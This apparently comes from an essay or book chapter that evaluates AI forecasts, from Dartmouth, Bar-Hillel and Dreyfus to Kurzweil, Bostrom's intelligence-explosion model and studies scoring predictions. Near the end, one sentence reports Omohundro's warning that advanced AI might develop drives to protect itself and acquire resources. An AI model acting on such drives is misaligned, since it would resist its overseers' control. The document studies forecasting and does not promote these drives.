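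Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, answers the objection that exponential trends always end. He accepts that rabbits in a new habitat eventually run out of room, and that every particular technology reaches a limit. But he argues that when one kind of computing approaches its limit, the pressure to find a successor increases. Engineers had already made four such changes on the way from early calculating machines to integrated circuits. He also thinks the physical limits of computing are very far off. He estimates that an ideal one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second, about 10¹⁶ times as many as all biological brains together.

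Kurzweil compares his law to thermodynamics, which predicts how a gas will behave although nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is too generous to his law, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of vast numbers of molecules, whereas Kurzweil generalised from four changes of technology. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* suggests that he may have chosen examples that fit and left out the many technologies that have violated the law.

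Some promises based on exponential growth have been kept, including the Human Genome Project's. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, the project was supposed to take 15 years, and after ten years only 2% of the work was complete. A straight-line forecast would have put it at 3% by the deadline. The project finished on time, which required the completed share to double about every eleven months. But biologists already had a method that worked on short stretches of DNA and knew how much DNA there was, so they needed to do the same thing faster and more cheaply. Many of AI's failures are different because nobody knows which operation to speed up.

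A writer can reasonably appeal to a trend when they can show that the failure shrinks as the measured quantity grows. The appeal loses support if the quantity stops growing, or if it keeps growing and the failure remains. To his credit, Vinge described what would count against his forecast. He wrote that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

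### A method still to come

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accused Kurzweil of relying on a *deus ex machina* to supply the software that faster computers would need to be useful. Kurzweil replied on Edge that his method was to reverse-engineer the human brain. He expected scientists to complete this by the late 2020s. They are nowhere near doing so, and the abilities of present AI systems came mostly from training on data. Kurzweil was still right to make a definite proposal, because it could be proved wrong.

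Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. This acknowledges that present methods may not be enough, but critics have little to test, since nobody can say in advance what the breakthroughs are or how many remain.

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised a similar habit, which he called "promissory materialism", in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neuroscientist John Eccles. Promissory materialists believed that brain research would one day explain the mind in purely physical terms, and that people would then stop talking about thoughts and feelings as anything separate. Popper complained that they had offered a promise about future science in place of an argument. A promise with no date cannot be shown to have failed if its supporters count every success as confirmation and every failure as a sign that the work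 is unfinished.

Defenders can fairly answer that all research programmes depend on promises, because research that has already succeeded needs no funding. Mitchell herself lists speech recognition, machine translation and protein folding among the advances that deep learning made possible, and each was once promised but not yet achieved. The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested a way to tell good programmes from bad ones. Progressive programmes predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, while researchers in degenerating programmes keep adjusting their theories to explain results they did not expect.

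By that standard, AI researchers' next promise deserves some trust, but less if it concerns a kind of problem on which they have made little progress. Expecting them to find a method they don't yet have is most reasonable when they have only recently started looking and are trying several different approaches. Each approach that fails should lower confidence that they will find one, especially by the predicted date.

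### AI that improves itself

Good's argument offers a way around the missing method, because the machines could find it. Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the formula

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system does its own research, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I², and intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's numerical example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18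 months.

Real quantities don't become infinite. Thorstad, a philosopher, recalls a famous 1960 model in which continued growth of this kind would have made the human population infinite by 2026. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that rapid growth would then continue through many orders of magnitude. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

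Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. A process also runs no faster than its slowest parts allow. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Physical and financial limits matter too. The best chips already have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people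 would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that recalcitrance falls. He assumed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to maintain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. That correction alone makes little difference, because doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort needed to add each transistor still fell enormously. With the corrected figure, Bostrom's model gives growth proportional to about I^1.8 instead of I², which still becomes infinite at a definite date.

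The argument therefore depends on whether transistors are a fair measure of intelligence, and Thorstad is right that they are not. But the chess ratings he prefers are also a problem, because their scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially depends on the scale, and neither side has a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of intelligence.

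Chalmers defended the opposite view with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was not very different from an average person, helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The objection is sound, and it leaves the intelligence explosion with little direct support. But Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Someone who expects AI to help researchers fix visual perception needs to assume only a modest advance of that kind.

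El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that sixty years had produced no instance of the self-improvement Good described, and that systems in experiments improved for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Two of his charts are weaker evidence than they look. One shows yearly gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, falling from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose, but gains have to shrink as scores near 100%. The other shows smooth progress with no sign of acceleration, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computation and a known scaling formula, so it would have been smooth whether or not AI was contributing ideas.

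His survey also ends in November 2025. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He is an interested party, and AI that speeds up research under human direction is still far from the intelligence explosion Good described. To test whether AI will remove a limitation, researchers could give AI systems the problem and a budget, then check the fix on held-out cases. If the systems repeatedly failed but did well at other research, that would count against the forecast. It is reasonable to expect AI to remove a limitation where AI already speeds up similar work.

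### A later date

When a deadline passes, a forecaster can keep the thesis and choose a new date, because missing a date does not refute the belief that something will eventually happen. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that more than a million fully self-driving Teslas would be on the road within a year. Mitchell reported in 2021 that this had not happened, and Musk went on making similar promises. But Waymo, another company, now carries paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities.

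A missed forecast should still weaken the belief that a limitation will be overcome. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that a limitation will disappear within twenty years, a 30% chance that it will disappear later, and a 10% chance that it never will. If the limitation remains after twenty years, the first possibility is ruled out. The other two were in the ratio of three to one, so the chance that the limitation will ever disappear falls from 90% to 75%. A forecaster who announces a new date but is still 90% confident that the limitation will disappear has not taken those twenty years into account.

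Postponing a predicted date is reasonable if the forecaster can explain the delay and point to intermediate goals that researchers have reached. Repeated missed dates without such progress count against the thesis as well as the timetable. Kurzweil, to his credit, has largely kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes him as even more confident in his 2024 book than in 2005.

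Pessimists also postpone their predicted dates. Kurzweil pointed out that early estimates had Moore's law ending in 2002, and that by 2005 Intel was predicting 2022. People who predicted that transistors would stop shrinking were right that they couldn't shrink forever, but for two decades this was a poor guide to what engineers would do next.

### A different goal

Forecasters can also change what they are forecasting. "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay by the writer Kevin Kelly, criticised Kurzweil's account of exponential growth. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and not a point at which anything becomes infinite. He presented this as a clarification, and it does remove a mathematical absurdity. But seeing ahead can be more or less difficult,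 so it is hard to say what would show that the Singularity had failed to happen.

AGI has the same problem. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In August he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. His criticism is fair, because companies and researchers define AGI so differently. But his January claim is not very informative unless others can check whether OpenAI has succeeded.

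A new definition is reasonable when people have learned that the old one measured the wrong thing, but suspect if it appears after the results and is easier to meet. A fair forecaster would report the outcome under both definitions.

### From "if" to "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann identified a related problem in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers would begin a sentence with a possibility, such as "if we can one day enhance the brain", and end it with a consequence that seemed to demand attention now. By then they were treating the possibility as a fact without further evidence, and readers who wanted to question it seemed to be avoiding an urgent moral problem.

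Kurzweil writes that we can anticipate technologies that are five, ten or twenty years away and work them into our plans. To live indefinitely, he proposes using today's knowledge to stay alive until biotechnology improves, then using biotechnology to stay alive until nanotechnology arrives. A healthy diet is sensible even if nanotechnology never arrives, but other choices are riskier. Thorstad notes that companies already sell brain preservation, and that people who expect a singularity soon might choose it while still alive, although the procedure would kill them.

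Defenders answer that prudent people routinely plan for events that may never happen. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. Nordmann's objection applies to writers who give no probability, or who give one at the start and have forgotten it by the time they make recommendations, but not to those who take the probability into account throughout, as Chalmers did with his 1% chance of explosive growth.

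### First steps

Bar-Hillel, who thought he had shown that good automatic translation was out of reach, coined the term "first-step fallacy". In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that the earliest programs had put researchers on a continuum leading to AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

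The comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because we know that trees end long before the moon, but we don't know where current AI methods end. Dreyfus was right that early success does not show that the same path reaches the goal, but anyone who thinks the path stops short needs a separate argument. Bar-Hillel's own example, translation, is a reason for caution about that conclusion, since Mitchell now counts translation between hundreds of languages among the things that have proved relatively easy for machines.

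Mitchell treats the first-step fallacy as one of four fallacies that lead to overconfidence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered all four in an online discussion of her paper that has the same title, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a step towards general intelligence because it could learn a new task from a few examples, and that it was misguided to deny this. This is the right kind of reply, because an improvement that carries over to tasks developers did not aim at is much better evidence of a step towards generality than a victory at chess.

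The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Moravec observed that computers could play draughts like an adult but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, since our senses and movement evolved over a billion years and abstract reasoning over a very short time. In 2016 Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second could soon be automated. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* consists of judgments of this kind, and ten years later the best model got just over half of them right.

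But Mitchell also named conversation as one of the hardest challenges, and LLMs became fluent at it within two years. Ngo extended Moravec's observation, reasoning that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. Another participant objected that mathematics, unlike a board game, is open-ended. Results from the Mathematical Olympiad have since supported Ngo's view, at least for problems that someone else has set.

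Mitchell's third warning is about "wishful mnemonics", a term Drew McDermott introduced in 1976. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott recommended calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could tell what it did. Mitchell extends the point to benchmarks. Models had beaten human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" in their names, partly by learning statistical shortcuts, and news outlets reported that computers could read better than people. Ngo agreed with this criticism. It applies equally to sceptics, who may describe a failure as "having no world model", which assumes a cause instead of describing what the system got wrong.

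The last assumption Mitchell challenges is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research on embodied cognition, the view that people's concepts depend on their bodies, senses and emotions. If so, more computing power may not produce human-level AI in a system that never acts in the world. Ngo found the idea hard to define. Some models already combined images with text, and some artificial agents already perceived and acted, so it was unclear what they still lacked. Mitchell's evidence is about how human minds work, and a machine might do the same tasks in another way. Her argument would be stronger if she identified tasks that a system without a body should keep failing.

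### How sceptics protect their forecasts

The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever a computer managed something new, critics said it was not really thinking. People now call this the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler is famous for the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If sceptics stop counting each task as intelligence once a machine masters it, AI will always appear to have failed.

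Kurzweil likes to answer by listing things that critics once said computers could not do but that computers can now do, as he did in a 2009 talk described in The New Atlantis. The list shows that those critics were wrong, but it includes only limitations that have been overcome, just as a sceptic's list of current failures includes only those that remain. To learn what proportion of limitations are overcome, we would need a list written before the outcomes were known.

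Critics are sometimes right to drop a task as a test of general intelligence after a machine has done it. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test. A critic who rejects a test for this reason should also name a better one and accept its result.

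Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) contains both good and bad arguments. He complains, with some justification, that believers in superhuman AI treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it more or less intelligent overall. He then calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, which would mean that no machine could ever meet it, however many things it did better than people. He also claims that very human-like thought requires very human-like tissue, but doesn't say what a silicon system would be unable to do. His one testable prediction is that no single AI will do everything people do better than they can.

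Claims that machines have "no real understanding" should also be judged by which failures they predict. Searle's version is about minds, so it predicts no particular failure. Mitchell's version is better because she infers a lack of understanding from errors that models make after small changes to an input, and that people would not make. A model that handled such changes reliably would therefore be evidence against her. In the discussion of her paper, one participant wished that she and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, would publish numerical forecasts, because he could not tell whether they expected AGI sooner or later than people who had published them.

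Sceptics can also claim too much credit for an old warning. According to Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, people are again citing Dreyfus, who criticised AI in 1965, as though present difficulties had vindicated him. The mathematician Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Dreyfus was writing about programs that followed explicit rules. Neural networks learn from data instead, so their failures confirm his diagnosis only if they have the same cause.

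Critics often explain these forecasts by the forecasters' motives. Kelly compares belief in superhuman AI to religion, Dreyfus saw in it a desperate wish to escape death, and El Louadi considers talk of superintelligence a distraction from the power of large companies. Kurzweil has never hidden his own motive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes how his father's early death led him to look for a way to bring the dead back to life. A strong wish, including a sceptic's wish that people remain special, is a good reason to check someone's evidence carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a machine will learn to count blocks.

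## The record of past predictions

People have made public forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and many of the deadlines have passed. The first forecasters were among the best qualified people to make them. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 studying "artificial intelligence", a term their proposal introduced. They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer.

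In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to reconstruct why people as capable as the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were so confident about AI. The organisers had often built a simple model of a complicated problem and got something useful to work. Computers were already doing calculations that had required skilled people, and nobody yet had good reason to think that understanding English would be much harder. A critic could have objected that the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, so expecting such machines to think meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

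Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth predictions "very wrong" and say that nobody had completed the tasks even by 2014. This is slightly harsh, because the organisers promised only an advance during the summer of 1956. LLMs have since become fluent in language, but their developers did not achieve this by writing the precise description that the organisers had in mind.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, made several forecasts in a 1957 talk that they published the next year. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but it took forty years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins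 conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Psychologists never put most of their theories into programs. In 1965 Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, which has still not happened.

Stories about early successes also grew as people repeated them. Papert traces one to the Dartmouth meeting, where Minsky proposed rules for proving theorems in geometry. Before anyone had written a program, researchers followed the rules by hand to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The rules led them to compare the triangle with its mirror image, ACB, which has the same sides and the same angle at A. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. In later versions of the story, a program had found this proof, and then a computer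 had invented it. The cybernetician Ross Ashby wrote that the proof settled forever whether a machine could produce something new. No machine had produced it, and the proof is at least as old as Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

### The box in the pen

Machine translation is a good test of a sceptical forecast because Bar-Hillel said exactly what he thought the obstacle was. He was also an insider. By his own account in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation in 1952. He estimated that by 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending $3 million a year. Many researchers believed at the time that a working system was close.

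Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to that survey, used a story about a boy called John who is looking for his toy box. He finally finds it. "The box was in the pen", the story continues, and John is very happy. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between two words. The argument then goes as follows:

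1. Anyone who knows English well takes "pen" to mean the enclosure.
2. Grammar and the neighbouring words do not settle the matter. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but need different translations of "pen".
3. Readers settle it because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.
4. Computers do not have this knowledge, and no existing dictionary or program supplies it.
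5. To supply it for every sentence of this kind, somebody would have to give the machine a universal encyclopedia, which is "utterly chimerical".
6. A fully automatic system will therefore make mistakes that a competent translator would not, so a person will have to check its work.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Bar-Hillel's colleagues always asked why they could not simply give the machine the missing facts. He answered that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. He allowed that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the same circumstances as a person.

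Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how many ambiguities a program had removed. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that left only four words undecided, with three meanings each, would reduce these to 81 and seem to have done nearly all of the work. He expected the remaining cases to take many times the effort already spent, and thought that a few percent would defeat "every conceivable effort".

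Bar-Hillel's prediction held for a long time. Macklovitch (1995), a translation researcher writing 35 years later, still thought the example demonstrated an "inescapable need" for knowledge beyond language. By 2025, LLMs could choose the right meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's story, although this is weak evidence because the example is famous and their training text must contain many discussions of it. Ordinary use provides better evidence. Millions of people read unedited machine translations of news, email and technical documents, and between widely used languages the results are often close to professional work. Quality is less dependable for literature and for languages with little written text, and people still check translations where a mistake could cause serious harm, as in medicine and law. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, and machines now meet it for much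 everyday prose but not for everything.

Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that people would have to give machines that knowledge by compiling facts and rules of inference by hand. That task may well be as hopeless as he said. Neural networks instead pick up a great deal about boxes and pens while learning to predict text, without anyone listing the facts.

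In *Machine Translation* (1953), Bar-Hillel wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters occupies 16 trillion bits, and it learns. The match in size is partly luck, since much smaller networks also translate well, but he was right about the importance of storage and learning. In a 1959 conference paper, he still listed machines that learn to translate among the problems worth investigating, but in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called speculation about using them premature. That was fair, because learning systems did not translate well for another half-century.

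His forecast also became stronger. In 1953 he said that fully automatic, accurate translation was out of the question "in the near future". In 1960 he ruled it out for the foreseeable future in the appendix, and wrote in the main survey that he could almost prove it unattainable altogether. By 1962 he was writing that machine output "will never approach" the work of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. His central argument was still that machines lacked background knowledge, which supported a forecast about the methods of his time but gave him little reason to drop the time limit.

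Bar-Hillel's practical advice was better than his prediction of "never". He told researchers to stop waiting for full automation and pair a machine with a human editor, which became common practice in the translation business. He also warned against programs that choose the most frequent meaning and produce smooth text, because their mistakes would appear "in a misleading and soothing disguise". The systems that eventually succeeded do use probabilities, though in a far more sophisticated way than he had in mind, and readers who don't know the original language still have trouble spotting their errors.

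### Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus's forecasts are harder to score, partly because people disagree about what he predicted. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, described a recurring pattern in which researchers had an early success, made confident promises and then ran into unexpected difficulties. Chess was one of his examples. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw in 35 moves.

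In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *MacHack Attack*, Dreyfus threatened to capture the computer's queen, but the program kept him in check until it could force an exchange of queens, then checkmated him in the middle of the board. That spring MacHack became the first program to beat a person in a rated tournament. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the Dreyfus game under a phrase from his report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

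*What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) shows that retellings turned Dreyfus's remark about one game in 1960 into a claim about all future machines. In 1997 a *Newsweek* article claimed Dreyfus had said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Twenty years later the philosopher Daniel Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reported him as saying that such machines would "forever" remain science fiction. But in his 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and he treated chess as such a problem.

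Dreyfus was less cautious than his defence suggests. He never said that computers could not play good chess, but the same report gave readers good reason to expect that they would not. It classified chess among "uncomputable games", and said that the boundary of what computers could do might be near and that significant progress on such problems would need a completely different kind of computer, more like the brain. Armstrong and colleagues see no reason to accept his later explanations, since in 1965 he plainly implied that progress would soon stop.

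Martin and Williams explain that Dreyfus went wrong about chess by considering only three ways a computer might play well. It could follow every possible line of play to the end, but there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many to search. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as computers do for the matchstick game nim, but nobody knew one for chess. Or it could copy the way strong players ignore most moves and study a few, but he thought experts could never put that skill into rules. He concluded that chess was uncomputable in practice, which follows only if there are no other ways.

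Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, stored 700,000 games by grandmasters and favoured moves that had worked well in them, so it used the experts' skill without anyone having to explain it. Stored games help mostly early in a game, though Martin and Williams make them the main lesson. Much of Deep Blue's strength came from examining about 200 million positions a second. From around 1969, programmers had found that their programs played better when they relied on computing power instead of discarding unpromising moves. A machine could win by searching far enough ahead to find better moves than its opponent, without searching to the end of the game.

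Papert had raised this kind of objection in 1968. He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could succeed. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers and wrote as though there were no numbers between "twenty" and "enormous". A task that was too much for the machines of the 1950s might still be manageable for a machine with a million times the capacity. Papert then asked whether the chess program MacHack counted as the kind of significant development that Dreyfus had ruled out. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had already failed. If it did not, because MacHack was no world champion, the boundary might lie beyond the ability of most people, and the researchers Dreyfus mocked were not deluded.

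Papert was less accurate about the rest of the field. He insisted that amateurs were mistaking a maturing science for a stalled one, but programs that manipulated explicit symbols and rules did stall. Armstrong and colleagues note that SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s, could obey an instruction to pick up a big red block in its simulated world but could not use those concepts in a more general setting. Dreyfus had explained why this would happen. People rely on context and unconscious recognition to cope with ambiguity, and experts know when to break rules of thumb. Armstrong and colleagues find him "astoundingly prescient" on these points, and often right for the right reasons.

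This part of his critique was about a method. When Dreyfus extended it to all digital computers, it held up badly, because neural networks that run on digital computers now do much of what he thought explicit rules could not. In 2007, five years before neural networks transformed image recognition, he said he figured he had won and his opponents had given up. *Mindless Machines*, an article against expert systems (programs built from rules that specialists supply), makes a claim of each kind within a few lines. The first, that no program using rules taken from experts will ever surpass those experts, has held up fairly well, although some expert systems matched specialists on narrow tasks. The article's evidence about expert systems could not establish the second, that most expertise depends on human qualities no machine can ever mimic.

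The philosopher Bernard Williams found a gap in the broader argument when he reviewed Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) for The New York Review of Books. Dreyfus had listed human abilities that he thought problem-solving required and machines could not have. Williams replied that some of these, such as telling the essential from the inessential, are part of solving a problem, and Dreyfus had not shown that machines could not do them. Others, such as the experience of a problem suddenly falling into place, might be impossible for a machine, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need them. In a letter to the editors, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, but argued that optimists still had to show how a machine could either ignore the human context or have it programmed in. That is a fair demand of anyone who promises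 results soon. But until optimists met it, the reasonable conclusion was that nobody knew how to build such a machine, not that "computers can't be clever", as Dreyfus maintained.

### Do experts forecast any better?

Famous predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, so researchers have tried to collect forecasts in bulk. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The predicted dates showed no sign of converging over the decades. More than a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

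Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Their later paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated this finding, reporting a standard deviation of 26 years for the experts' dates and 27 for the non-experts'. Readers could easily conclude that AI researchers knew no more about the subject than anyone else.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column recorded how a person had reached a prediction. It apparently marked forecasts that rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, even if a non-expert made the forecast. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the number of experts in the 2012 paper. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good all appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending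 on whether they had given reasons for a given prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the kind of person who had made them:

| Forecaster | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

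The data are sparse, as Armstrong warned, but these groups seem to differ. People working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, possibly because they knew more, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. The table does not show which explanation is correct, because it records what people expected but not who was right. The correction therefore removes a reason to dismiss experts but does not show that their predictions are reliable.

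Research on expert judgment gives further reason to doubt predictions of AGI. Armstrong and colleagues cite findings that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting AGI may never get the feedback that a weather forecaster gets daily. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which is work that people know how to do, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century. A limitation with no demonstrated mechanism may need insight, and then even an expert's predicted date should have wide error bars.

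### Five cases and a scorecard

Besides Dartmouth and Dreyfus, Armstrong and colleagues examined Searle's argument about minds, Kurzweil's forecasts, and a paper by Steve Omohundro on the "drives" that advanced AI systems might develop, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. They judged Omohundro's paper much better as a warning of what could happen than as a forecast of what must happen. From Searle they extracted the prediction that AI built on symbols with suggestive names would fail, and counted it as correct. That judgment is generous, because Searle explicitly allowed that a program could behave just like a person and still understand nothing. An author should get less credit for a prediction extracted from an argument by later readers who know what happened than for one the author wrote down.

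Armstrong and colleagues' comparison of Dartmouth with Dreyfus is more useful. In 1965 a careful observer would have trusted the computer scientists, who had built working machines, over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no technical training. But Dreyfus turned out to be the better guide to the next few decades. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists should have treated his analysis as possibly right and watched whether the pattern of success and disappointment he described continued. They do not conclude that people should generally believe outsiders, who are usually wrong.

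Kurzweil gave them much more to count. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged these in random order and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments:

| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
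| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

One volunteer made almost a third of the assessments, but averaging each volunteer's results separately changed the figures by only about one percentage point. A less rigorous exercise on a volunteering website produced lower ratings, with 57% of verdicts "false" or "weakly false". Kurzweil rated his predictions much higher, judging 102 of 108 correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another.

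Armstrong and colleagues consider it impressive that volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true, because many of the predictions were quite specific. They may be right, but they had no comparison group. Kurzweil's result would show skill if other engineers forecasting the same 172 matters in 1999 had scored 30%, but not if they had scored 50%. The gap between the volunteers' ratings and his own is more informative, because a forecaster who counts most of his misses as hits cannot learn much from them. Armstrong and colleagues sensibly advise paying more attention to his model of steadily improving computers than to his personal judgment. Success with that model is still limited evidence about his 2029 date for human-level AI, because cheaper and faster computers may not be enough to produce it.

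### Which forecasts history can score

A forecast that machines will *never* do something can be proved wrong at any time, but it can never be confirmed. Suppose that sceptics made 100 such forecasts in 1960 and that half of them were true. If machines had done 30 of the supposedly impossible things by now and would do another 20 later, there would currently be 30 failures, no successes and 70 open cases. Someone who counted only settled cases would conclude that sceptics are always wrong, although half of their forecasts were right.

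Forecasts with deadlines distort the record in a different way. Simon and Newell's chess prediction missed its 1967 deadline and still counts as a failure, even though a machine later did what they said it would. Missed deadlines like this make optimists seem more wrong about what is possible than they were. Sceptics who said "never" and were eventually proved wrong seem less reliable about the near future than they were. Bar-Hillel was wrong in the long run, but his advice would have been useful to anyone planning a translation service in 1960.

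People also remember some predictions better than others. They retell the stories of Dreyfus and MacHack, and of the box in the pen, because these have a clear ending and make somebody look foolish. A sceptic who said in 1960 that household robots were a long way off was right for decades, but people are less likely to retell a prediction like that because it makes a dull story.

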